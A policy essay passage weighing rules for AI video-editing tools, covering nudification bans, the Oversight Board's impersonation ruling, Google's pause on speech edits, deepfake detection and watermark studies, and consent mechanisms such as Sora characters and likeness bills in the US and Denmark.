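The EU's rule for tools is now stronger than its rule for platforms. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues note in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal and places its strictest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. They found live manipulated images of only eight members, all women. For another 22, the association consisted of pages that put a link to an undressing tool next to the politician's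 biography or portrait.

Pages that offer a nudification tool connect the two halves of the law, because they contain no illegal image until a visitor uses the tool. On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading through their services.

### Sexualised impersonation as a sign of missing consent

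All these rules depend on consent, which platforms and tools can't determine from a picture. The Oversight Board proposed a default for such cases after an Instagram user posted an eight-second video in September 2025. The video, reportedly AI-generated, showed a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day and two users reported it, but no human reviewed it. One of those users appealed to the Board, saying the video impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account.

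When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists decided to leave the video up for adults only. Meta's rule on intimate imagery applies only when the setting is private and non-commercial, the person is nude or nearly nude, and there is a sign that the person did not consent. That sign can be a vengeful caption, an independent source such as the police or the media, or a report from the person shown. Meta had no such sign and concluded that nothing indicated the woman was real. It added that it would have removed the video if she had reported it herself.

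The Board overturned the decision and ruled that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". It recommended that Meta add AI-generated sexualised impersonation of real people to its list of signs of non-consent. Its main reason was the burden on victims to report such videos. A woman without an account may never see the video, and private people seldom have journalists or the police to report it for them. The Board also rejected labels and age limits as substitutes for removal, because sharing and viewing such images harms the people depicted even when nobody thinks the images are real.

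Meta objected that it cannot verify whether a third party speaks for the person shown, so false reports could lead it to remove images that consenting adults had shared. The Board had already conceded in 2024 that its presumption would sometimes lead to the removal of a consensual image, and it accepted this because the harm from nonconsensual images is so severe. The Board also allowed Meta to conclude that the woman in a picture is fictional if the poster discloses the use of AI and nothing in the context suggests a real person.

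The Board's reasoning applies more strongly to a tool that edits uploads. Meta had to work out from a finished video whether the woman was real and whether AI had altered her. The provider of an editing tool usually knows both from the start. The only open question is whether the person in the footage agreed to the edit, and it is reasonable to refuse by default until someone shows that they did.

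### What a strict rule costs at the edges

A parent might upload a video of a toddler in a paddling pool and ask for warmer colours. The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate material exempts edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts, but its ban concerning children has no such exemption. The clip is still lawful, because the directive that defines child sexual abuse material covers sexual conduct and depictions with a primarily sexual purpose. Since software cannot reliably judge purpose, a cautious provider may refuse every edit of footage with an undressed child. The parent then has to correct the colours in another program, which is a minor inconvenience. Families would suffer far more if the provider refused all footage of children, including birthday parties and school plays, or suspended a parent's account because of an automatic flag. A narrower rule would permit changes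 to light and background but refuse any edit that removes a child's clothing or makes a pose sexual, whoever asks.

Swimwear is harder because a shop may let customers see themselves in a bikini, while a user may use the same edit to humiliate a classmate. The EU's ban covers neither case, since it exempts partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. For the same reason, it would probably not cover a tool that made the video in the Instagram case. Minnesota's law may reach further. According to Fortune (2026), xAI argued that the law's definition of an "intimate part" includes body parts that people routinely show in public. Refusing every edit that leaves a person wearing less would protect the classmate but prevent the shop's customers from trying on swimsuits.

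Even that rule would miss some serious harm, and so would a filter for nudity. Experts told the Oversight Board that in some conservative communities, a fabricated video of a fully clothed woman with men can lead to forced marriage or violence.

When footage already shows bare skin, a model can avoid many wrong refusals by comparing the edited clip with the original. A swimming coach who replaces the background of a lesson exposes nobody further. Medical edits sometimes do expose more, for example when a teacher wants to simulate an examination on a recorded patient. The European Union permits such edits with the patient's explicit consent, and exceptionally without it for diagnosis and treatment when the patient cannot consent. A general video tool that refuses all these medical edits mostly inconveniences professionals, who can use specialist software instead.

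An adult performer who wants to alter their own explicit scene loses more from a refusal, because it affects their work. The three views differ on this case. Someone who wants to block all edits of this kind would refuse, while someone who relies on consent would allow the edit once the tool had verified the performer's consent. The EU allows the edit only with consent to that particular change, so a performer who agreed to film one scene has not agreed to a different sexual act that an editor adds later.

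## The case for switching off speech edits

Google has switched off speech edits of uploaded footage for everyone, including people who want to change their own words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), a short document on the model and its safeguards, states that the model can change people's speech when it edits video, but adds, "For now, we are restricting this capability". Google first wants to learn how to offer the function safely and responsibly. In its launch post, the company wrote that it was still testing edits to audio and speech. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* attributes that statement to Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind and mentions that other outlets took it as a deliberate step back.

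Neither document names the harm that Google wants to prevent, so most of the argument for the restriction has to come from inference.

### The argument, premise by premise

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The model can change what a person in real footage appears to say. | Google |
| Google does not yet know how to offer this safely. | Google |
| Viewers believe altered words in real footage unusually readily. | Inference |
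| The system cannot check what the uploader wants the video for. | Inference |
| Marking the video as AI-edited does not prevent enough of the harm. | Inference; Google watermarks every Omni video and still withholds speech edits |
| The harm outweighs what honest users lose. | Inference; Google offers avatars as a partial substitute |

The claim that a tool cannot check purpose is hard to dispute, since the same request can produce a farewell sketch or a forgery. The provider could ask what the video is for, but a forger would lie. Proof that the uploader is the speaker would not rule out a forgery either. A contractor who promised on video to finish a roof by June could change "June" to "July", and the only person shown would have consented to the edit.

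A provider that switches off speech edits avoids all these judgements, such as recognising senators or guessing whether a joke is friendly. A forger also gains nothing by lying about the purpose of an edit.

The argument could support a stronger conclusion than Google's. "For now" describes a pause for testing, but someone who thinks no tool will ever be able to check purpose would keep speech edits off indefinitely.

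### How well viewers spot altered words

Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*. They took real clips of people talking and replaced the speech with either other words from the same speaker or a different person's voice. In some clips they changed only the soundtrack. In others, a program called Wav2Lip also redrew the mouth to match the new words. Ten viewers aged 21 to 27 then judged whether each clip was real or manipulated.

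When only the soundtrack was changed, viewers caught 87% of the clips that used a different person's voice and 88% of those that used the speaker's own voice. When the lips matched the new soundtrack, they caught 37% and 35%, respectively. Using a different person's voice made the edits hardly any easier to catch, presumably because viewers didn't know how the speakers normally sounded.

This comparison had only ten viewers, and Zong and colleagues present it as exploratory. The clips lasted less than seven seconds, and the new words came from other recordings instead of a forger's script. A manager who sees a video of an employee resigning has other evidence, such as whether the employee seemed unhappy last week. But Wav2Lip dates from 2020, and newer programs probably match lips better.

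Larger studies also found that people are poor judges, though they used a mix of different kinds of fakes. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 80 clips from two older collections, half of them fake. Participants judged 63% of one collection and 60% of the other correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They learned the right answer after every clip, but when they later judged the same clips again, they reached only 68% on both collections and overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 points.

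Results were better in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), where 24 people judged whether the speaker in a clip was the person named. They were right 81% of the time but accepted 27% of the fakes. Spotting a false identity is of little use against a speech edit, because the footage shows the real person.

These studies support the claim that viewers often believe altered words, but not that altered words are unusually convincing, because none of them compared speech edits with other edits of the same footage. Viewers caught 36% of the lip-synced clips in the study by Zong and colleagues, while those in the study by Brison and colleagues caught 61% of face swaps and 59% of erased objects. But the viewers in the second study were also readier to call anything fake, and rejected 24% of the real clips, against 8% in the first. Subtracting these false alarms, a rough way to measure how well people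 tell fakes from real clips, leaves 28 points for altered words, 37 for face swaps and 35 for erased objects. A gap of seven to nine points between two unrelated studies, one of them with ten viewers, is weak support for treating speech edits differently from other edits.

Altered speech is also hard to recognise by ear. In *Detecting the Undetectable* (2025), 17 listeners rated 60 recordings each and had more trouble noticing words filled in by a neural network than words an editor had cut and pasted. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged genuine recordings less accurately than most kinds of fake. If people who expect fakes start to doubt real speech, convincing speech edits also harm speakers who have never been faked, though one company can do little to prevent this by switching the edits off.

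Flaws in deepfakes still protect viewers to some extent. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that flaws in deepfaked faces and voices made a message less credible. That protection will shrink as the tools improve. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, lists more natural speech among the improvements promised in the latest version.

### How well software spots them

A provider would have less reason to refuse speech edits if other people's software could reliably detect them afterwards. Zong and colleagues built a detector that compares the sound with the mouth movements moment by moment. It classified 96% of their test clips correctly, including about 94% of the lip-synced ones that had fooled most viewers. It caught 519 of 627 fakes (83%) made with a lip-syncing program absent from its training data. The test did not cover compressed video.

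*AV-Deepfake1M++* (2025) reports the results of a contest to detect fakes in picture and sound. Detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video. The winner scored 0.978, while an older standard detector scored 0.551, barely better than chance. Entrants had trained on examples from the same collection, but they still found it much harder to locate the altered moment within a video than to tell whether the video was fake.

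Detectors generally do well on the kinds of fake they were trained on and much worse on others. *PartialEdit* (2025) reports that detectors trained on older spliced recordings failed on edits by newer speech models. *Partially Edited Audio* (2026), a survey, reports a similar drop when detectors trained only on fully generated speech are tested on partly edited recordings. Training on recordings with short altered passages prepares detectors for both kinds. But *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization* (2026) notes that a detector with a good overall score can still do poorly on particular kinds of edit. For example, it might catch inserted sentences but miss a single inserted "not".

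Video detectors have the same weakness. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on wholly synthetic videos of people. Those that examine faces scored on average 27 AUC points (out of 100) lower than on an older test set, and heavy compression lowered their scores by another 23. In the study by Brison and colleagues, seven detectors estimated the probability that partly altered clips were fake. Their average estimates ranged from 0.1% to 41%, although most of the detectors had scored above 90% on their original test sets. So a newspaper that receives a video of a senator's withdrawal cannot rely on software to find the false sentence.

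### Allowing the edit and marking it

The main alternative to switching off speech edits is to allow them and attach provenance data, so that viewers or platforms can recognise edited footage. C2PA and SynthID are two common ways to attach it.

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can list the program that made the video and the changes that program made. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the video's contents. The program signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the video or the record, the check fails. But the record is separate from the picture, so it disappears if a website saves an upload in its own format without copying the record. A video without a record may therefore be real, or it may be an edited video that lost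 its record.

SynthID hides a mark in the picture by making tiny changes to the pixels that people cannot see but a matching detector can recognise. Because the mark is part of the frames, it can survive ordinary compression, unlike an attached record. Google developed SynthID, and OpenAI and Runway now use it too.

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools in September 2026, uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and downloaded them again where they could. The platforms had removed most of the attached data, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for had survived. The test was small, and because each copy went through only one platform, it does not show what remains after a clip has passed through several.

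A surviving mark helps only if someone looks for it. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, even though 15 of the 17 files had carried a detectable signal. They labelled every upload from Gemini, but TikTok and YouTube did not label those from OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts they had found by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", and identified 43 as deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. Viewers may also miss a label, since Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in a post's description.

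Since August 2026, EU law has required providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to their output, with four extra months for systems already on the market. It also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them visibly, but exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. An uploader who edits footage of a colleague to fake a resignation out of spite might claim that exemption.

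Viewers also can't tell from a watermark what has changed. SynthID puts the same mark on a genuine speech with warmer colours as it would on one with altered words. C2PA records can be more specific, but according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), researchers still know little about how to connect a notice with the altered part of a picture.

### What labels do to belief

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a confession they know is fake. One of their three experiments, with 275 participants in seven groups, used a deepfake of a local official admitting to taking a bribe. Of those who saw it without a warning, 86% considered him guilty because of the video, compared with 47% of those who had first read that this particular video was a deepfake. In a control group for whom noise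 covered the incriminating words, 10% did. The warning therefore removed about half of the video's effect.

Some participants probably did not believe the warning, but even among those who had read one and agreed that the video was fake, 45% still relied on the video to judge the man guilty. A third experiment, with 223 people, used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. A warning lowered the share who believed her confession from 88% to 56%.

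Both characters were fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were asked to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule this out, and the effect on opinions of a real colleague could be smaller. One video was a face swap and the other was fully generated, so neither was a speech edit, though a speech edit could also add a false confession. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that discrediting the witness in a deepfake did not make a warning more effective.

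Labels can also change how people judge real videos and unlabelled material. When the real bribery video carried a false warning, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty based on it fell from 90% to 66%. A guilty politician could exploit the same doubt by calling a genuine recording fake. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which items without a warning gained credibility because others had one, even after the researchers had explained the labelling policy. If platforms label only a third of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects, the rest may seem more credible.

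Labels can also harm honest users. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. A labelled Spanish dub could therefore make an accurate lecture less believable. The size of such effects is uncertain, and most of this research concerns still images or text. For example, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a written article on a representative sample of British adults and found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy.

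Marking is useful but does not replace refusal in the worst cases. In the experiments on confessions, every viewer got a plain warning before the video, yet about half of the effect remained. Few viewers of a forged resignation would get such a clear warning.

### What honest users lose

Zong and colleagues mention film production, dubbing and assistive communication as legitimate uses of the techniques they tested. Those who want speech edits switched off can reply that most people who use the techniques for these purposes have other options.

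A lecturer who wants a Spanish version can add subtitles or a translator's voice over the original. Viewers then know that the lecturer did not speak Spanish, which defenders of the ban may see as an advantage. But subtitles don't help blind people or small children, and a good translator costs money. Someone who gave the wrong date in a talk can put a correction on the screen, which leaves the original recording intact. An on-screen correction looks clumsy in a short advertisement, where the speaker would do better to record the sentence again.

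The reply is weakest for people with impaired speech. A woman whose illness has slurred her words may want her family to hear them clearly in her own voice, which subtitles cannot provide.

Film studios lose the least, because they can buy specialist software and get the actor's consent in a contract. But forgers can use other software too. Wav2Lip produced convincing fakes in the study by Zong and colleagues, and the misleading Obama video that Full Fact examined was made with splicing alone. Google's restriction therefore mainly stops people who would make a fake on impulse because the tool is already on their phone. Its value depends largely on how many such people there are, which is unknown.

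Google's avatars replace few of these uses. *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that a user of Vids, Google's video maker for office work, needs only a selfie and a short voice recording to create an avatar. Users may create avatars only of themselves, a limit meant to rule out the forged resignation while allowing people to make new announcements. But avatars cannot alter existing footage, and a film crew cannot use one to give an actor a new line unless the actor creates the avatar. Someone who has already lost their voice may be unable to supply the recording.

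Avatars are also a poor substitute for dubbing. On its Workspace site, Google limits them to adults who have set English as their primary language. A teacher in Madrid who uses Google's products in Spanish would have to change that setting to use one.

### Actions that mislead without words

A ban on speech edits would not stop an uploader from altering footage to show a protester throwing a stone. Gemini Omni can already make false actions look convincing. AI Directory summarises a test in The Verge in which the reviewer Allison Johnson uploaded a neutral selfie video and asked for a clip of herself eating spaghetti. Her husband believed the clip was real. This is only an anecdote, but he knows her face better than most viewers know a stranger's.

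Smaller changes can mislead too. *Detecting Localized Deepfake Manipulations Using Action Unit-Guided Video Representations* (2025) describes edits to smiles, expressions of disgust and gaze direction, some visually indistinguishable from the original. Researchers have paid less attention to false events than to false faces and voices. Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026), in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, reviewed ten collections of altered video or audio and found none designed for a short generated scene in the middle of real footage. Their own test set has 100 such videos, but they show rooms, landscapes and animals instead of people.

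There are two practical reasons to treat speech edits differently from action edits. First, a speech edit can make a senator announce her withdrawal or make someone order a payment, and few gestures are that precise. Second, speech edits are easy to define. Action edits include much of what people want from a video editor, even having a man pet a cat. Switching them all off would make the tool much less useful, while switching off only the harmful ones would require judging the user's purpose, which the ban was supposed to avoid.

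But false actions are no less harmful than false words. A video edited to show a protester throwing a stone can pass for proof of a crime, and the protester may find it harder to refute than a senator would find a faked speech when the real one is on record. If a convincing result and an unknown purpose were enough to justify a ban, many action edits would have to be banned too. The case for singling out speech therefore depends on how little users would lose, since speech edits have a fairly narrow set of uses, many of which have substitutes. That is a good reason for a temporary restriction like Google's, but a much weaker reason to permanently refuse a lecturer who can prove that the face and voice are their own, even if the contractor with the altered promise could pass the same check.

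## The case for requiring the depicted person's consent

Supporters of a consent requirement would let a lecturer dub their own lecture but would refuse the same edit of anyone who has not agreed to it. They argue that a person's face and voice belong to that person, so putting words in someone's mouth without permission is wrong even if every viewer knows the video is fake.

A complaint by Zelda Williams, daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, fits this view. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open AI to crack down on deepfakes after backlash in Hollywood* (2025), she called AI videos of her father "disgusting" and "not what he'd want". She knew they were fake, so a watermark would not have resolved her objection.

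For performers, a likeness is also a source of income. The United Talent Agency, which represents actors, said that using a likeness without "consent, credit or compensation" is exploitation. Payment can make up for lost income, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't want to appear in the video at any price. In a statement published by Representative Salazar's office, US senator Chris Coons called for the same protection for everyone, "no matter if you’re Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington".

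The principle needs a limit, because people have never controlled every use of their image. Comedians imitate politicians, and journalists show footage of people who would rather not be in it. A defender of the consent requirement can answer that impersonators visibly use their own bodies, while an edit uses a person's recorded face and voice to show that person doing something they never did. This answer supports requiring consent for speech edits, action edits, replacement and sexualised edits. It doesn't support requiring consent from thirty wedding guests to make the colours in a video warmer, as the strictest clauses at OpenAI and Runway appear to do.

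### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

When OpenAI released Sora 2, it promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) to take measures to block depictions of public figures who had not set up a likeness of their own. Users still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, some of which showed him with Michael Jackson and Ronald McDonald. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the US union for screen actors and other performers, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

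On 20 October 2025, Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI and three organisations of talent agents issued a joint statement. The statement, reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), acknowledges that some Sora videos had used Cranston's voice and likeness "without consent or compensation", although OpenAI's policy had required an opt-in from the start. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE, it also promised that everyone, not only performers, could decide whether and how Sora may simulate them.

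OpenAI and the union therefore agreed on the rule, but its enforcement had failed. The union's negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told NPR (2025) that the danger should concern all Americans. Cranston, backed by a union and two large agencies, got a response within three weeks of the launch. But a nurse whose colleague puts her in a video would have to find the video and complain on her own.

### Four ways to establish consent

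With attestation, the user uploads a picture and declares that the people in it have agreed. Sora accepted photos of family and friends on this basis from March 2026. The declaration doesn't prove that they agreed, since they take no part in the process and may never learn of the video. Attestation still has some use, because it may prompt an uploader to ask a friend first, and a false declaration gives the provider a clear reason to close the account.

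With Sora's characters and Google's avatars, the depicted person instead records her own face and voice, and the provider stores the likeness under her account. When a user requests a video with that likeness, the system checks whether she has given that user access. On Sora she could share her character with other people and revoke their access at any time, while Google doesn't allow sharing.

A live recording is good evidence that the person was present and took part, particularly if she has to repeat a phrase the app has just selected. A selfie is weaker evidence, because many people have photos of their friends on their phones. PPC Land (2026) calls the selfie and short audio clip that Google requires "low barriers to entry" and doesn't mention any check that they come from the account holder. No recording can prove that she took part freely, since an employer can tell staff to record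 themselves. The method leaves out everyone without an account, including small children, the dead and most strangers in the background.

Both products put people into new videos rather than altering existing footage, but an editing tool could use the same recordings. It would compare each face and voice in an uploaded clip with those of people who have given the uploader access, and refuse the edit if any face or voice had no match. It would not need to identify the unmatched person. But it might not recognise a lecturer in twenty-year-old footage, and it might accept a lookalike.

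A provider could also ask the depicted person to approve every edit. The uploader submits the clip and the instruction, the tool makes a draft that only the depicted person can see, and she approves or rejects it. If she changes her mind later, the provider deletes its copy and refuses further edits. Sora offered part of this after a video was made. According to OpenAI, people could see and delete any video that others made with their character, including unpublished drafts.

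The depicted person's approval of a finished draft is the strongest proof that they agreed to that particular edit. But they may not have foreseen where the video would end up, and withdrawing consent does not delete copies that others have downloaded. Asking for approval each time is also slow. A famous actor would receive too many requests to read, and people the uploader cannot contact would never get to answer.

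With a registry of objections, the provider instead records who objects and treats everyone else as having consented. Someone who objects sends the provider pictures of her face and perhaps a voice sample. The provider converts these into numerical descriptions of her features, and a filter compares every upload with them. OpenAI has accepted objections from public figures for its image model and from the estates of dead people for Sora, though without describing such a filter.

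The registry records objections, but a person's absence from it doesn't prove that they consent, because most people have never heard of the tool that someone is using on their picture. They would also have to register with every provider and give each one the facial data they want to protect. An office worker, unlike a senator, has no staff to do this.

The table shows how the four methods apply to six of the ten sample requests, assuming that nobody has asked the depicted person in advance and that only the senator has objected.

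| Request | Attestation | Recording tied to an account | Permission for each edit | Registry of objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish dub | Allowed | Allowed once the lecturer has recorded themselves | Allowed | Allowed |
| Passer-by | Allowed if the uploader lies | Blocked | Blocked, since the uploader cannot reach the stranger | Allowed |
| Birthday joke | Allowed if the uploader lies | Allowed if the friend has given the uploader access | Allowed if the friend approves, but no longer a surprise | Allowed |
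| Resignation | Allowed if the uploader lies | Allowed if the colleague has given the uploader access | Blocked when the colleague sees the draft | Allowed |
| Singing senator | Allowed if the uploader lies | Blocked | Blocked unless the senator enjoys the joke | Blocked |
| Stone-thrower | Allowed if the uploader lies | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

Under attestation, users who lie fare better than honest users in five of the six cases. The friend and the colleague record their permissions before anyone has written the words they will appear to say, so a provider can't use the recordings to tell the joke from the resignation. A provider could combine two of the methods by using recordings to identify the people in the clip, then asking them about any edit that changes their words or actions.

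### Consent to one use stretched to another

After the journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her Sora likeness to everyone, a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of women with large pregnant bellies, and Notopoulos immediately recognised the video as fetish content (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Notopoulos had chosen the setting herself, so a check for consent would have found nothing wrong. But she could not have listed in advance every use she would reject. Willison doubts that any classifier could protect people from this kind of misuse, because fetishes vary so widely. A video of a pregnant woman is usually harmless, and in this case only the rest of the profile showed what the video was for.

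Narrower permissions would help more than better guesses about a user's purpose. At launch, OpenAI's example of a preference was a character who always wears a fedora. By March 2026, users could turn on stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. A limit on major changes would probably have stopped the pregnancy video, whatever the stranger wanted it for. But the stricter settings were optional, so they protected only people who had already thought about the risk.

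Consent can also outlast the situation in which someone gave it. During the 2023 actors' strike, SAG-AFTRA's negotiators accused the studios of seeking to use actors' digital likenesses forever, according to the encyclopaedia article *No Fakes Act*. The studios disputed this, and the two sides agreed on terms for digital replicas that November. A US bill would now limit licences for such replicas to ten years, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Ten years is still a long time, because a video tool's capabilities can change completely within a year. For example, a person who agreed in 2024 to let friends animate her photo did not have today's speech edits in mind.

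### Groups and bystanders

If an edit needs the consent of everyone in the footage, people will rarely be able to edit footage of large groups. Suppose each of thirty wedding guests has a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all thirty agree is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and it is lower still if the couple cannot reach some of them.

A tool could require consent only from the people whose words, actions or appearance the edit changes. It would then have to leave everyone else unchanged, but a model that regenerates the whole picture might alter them too. For a speech edit, the tool could reduce this risk by regenerating only the area around the speaker's mouth.

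An edit of one person can also harm another whose face and voice are unchanged. Suppose that only one of two business partners filmed at dinner has agreed to a speech edit. If the uploader makes her say that her partner took money from the till, his silence looks like an admission. To prevent this harm, a consent rule would have to require agreement from everyone the new words concern, including people who are not in the clip and whom face comparison therefore could not find.

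Asking a passer-by for consent to remove her from footage is much more intrusive than removing her. Because removal erases a stranger's likeness instead of using it, a consent rule could let uploaders remove strangers without asking and still require consent for edits that make them wave or throw stones. If the stranger was the only witness to an accident, removing her could mislead an insurer, and her consent would not make that acceptable.

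### Permission from the dead

OpenAI could not ask Martin Luther King Jr. for consent to depict him in Sora videos. In October 2025, the company paused videos of him and said, in a joint statement with his estate, that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" (Graves, 2025, *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*).

Family control is not the same as consent. Zelda Williams can judge better than most people what her father would have wanted, but relatives can disagree, and an estate may have a financial interest in agreeing. The pause also depended on somebody with standing to complain noticing the videos, and most dead people have no organisation that looks after their image.

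Protection under Denmark's proposed law, discussed below, would end 50 years after a person's death, according to Dennemeyer, an intellectual property firm. King was killed in 1968, so his protection would already have ended. A grandfather who died in 1980 would be protected until 2030, and Robin Williams, who died in 2014, until 2064. A tool can easily apply a fixed period when the person in the footage is identified, but old home videos seldom come with names and dates of death.

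People who record their likeness could also state, while they are alive, whether relatives may use it after their death, and for what. A woman with a terminal illness might allow her family to make her old recordings clearer but forbid them to generate new sentences in her voice.

### Likeness bills in the United States and Denmark

The NO FAKES Act, which is still a bill, would make much of this view US law. According to Donaldson (2026), it would give every individual a federal right to control the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas. People and companies that produced or distributed a replica without authorisation would be liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the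 Senate floor* (2026).

Liability for producing replicas could affect companies that provide editing tools as well as their users. OpenAI still supported the Senate bill when it was first introduced, as did Disney and SAG-AFTRA, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). The 2026 version has exceptions for speech protected by the First Amendment. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes a new exclusion for non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions that seek no commercial advantage.

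An earlier draft of Denmark's bill was supposed to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the bill didn't reach parliament until 8 October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it can take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Somebody had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

Denmark's draft copyright rules would forbid people to publish realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without that person's consent, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The October bill still allows satire, parody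 and political or social criticism, with a similar limit, according to *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (Euronews, 2026).

The Danish rule on appearance and voice applies to publication, so an uploader who keeps an altered clip on their phone would not break it. It would give people a right to have videos removed from platforms, but would not clearly require a tool to refuse the edit. The rule also applies only in Denmark, and Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, concedes that a video removed from a platform there could still appear to users in other countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) suggests that the Danish initiative may demonstrate a need for an EU-wide category of illegal content.

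Denmark has put protection of a person's likeness into its copyright act, which Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) consider the wrong place for it. Copyright serves economic and cultural aims by encouraging people to create works, but a person's likeness exists without that incentive. The choice matters for consent because owners can usually sell their property. If rights in a likeness work like copyright, a young actor might sign them away for a fee, whereas a personal right could let the actor object later to a degrading use.

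### Whether consent gives the powerful a veto

A consent requirement would let a senator block edits that mock her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, opposes the NO FAKES Act largely for this reason. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) argues that a broad property right in someone's look, voice and general style would restrict many kinds of protected expression. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, warns that the bill will make it easier to suppress lawful commentary.

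Requiring consent for every edit could also obstruct reporting. If a bystander films a police officer hitting a man at night and a journalist wants to brighten the footage, the officer could block the edit. This is a strong reason to require consent only for edits that change what people appear to say, do or look like.

Graves also worries about political pressure. After the decision on King, a president could complain that Sora treats him unfairly and threaten a company's data-centre deals until it gives in. Some image generators might then produce mockery of only one party, and others might stop showing real people altogether.

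Supporters of likeness laws reply that lawmakers can write exceptions. RIAA, the US recording industry's trade association, cites a White House framework that calls for protection against unauthorised replicas with "clear exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting" and other protected works. The framework also recommends that Congress prevent people from abusing such a law to stifle speech. According to Manatt, the 2026 bill would penalise false takedown notices.

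Exceptions resolve much of the objection in court, where a judge can watch the finished video and hear both sides. They are harder to apply in a tool that must accept or refuse an edit within seconds, without information about where the video will appear. The legal terms can also be unclear. A question to Denmark's culture minister, published by the Danish parliament (Folketinget), raises a warning by the think tank Justitia that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". The limit on the satire exception could therefore leave satirists unsure what they may publish.

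When in doubt, a cautious company will probably side with the person depicted. Ground News reports penalties of up to $750,000 under NO FAKES, and quotes Amy Bos of the trade group NetChoice, who sees a "dangerous financial incentive" for platforms to remove lawful content. If a tool wrongly refuses a comedian's parody, the comedian can usually do little more than try another tool.

The public loses little when a friend or colleague with no public role can veto an edit. Consent is therefore a good default for speech and action edits of private people, provided that the tool asks them rather than relying on the uploader's claim that they agreed. A senator's refusal alone should not decide whether an edit is allowed. To allow the singing senator without her consent but still refuse the false withdrawal, a tool has to judge whether viewers would mistake the altered speech for a real one, which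 it cannot learn from her consent or refusal.

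## The case for refusing only harm and deception

Supporters of the third view judge an edit by what it is likely to do to people. They want a tool to refuse to help deceive, defraud or humiliate someone, but not to refuse an edit merely because a real person appears in the footage. They would let it make the video of the singing senator without asking her, because they think citizens should be free to mock the people who govern them.

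Refusing only harmful or deceptive edits places little burden on honest users. They could brighten a wedding video without asking every guest for consent, or remove a passer-by they will never meet. The rule also covers frauds that requiring consent cannot stop, such as a claimant faking a limp in footage of themselves for an insurance claim. However, the model has to predict how a video will affect an audience it knows nothing about.

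### Joanne Jang's argument

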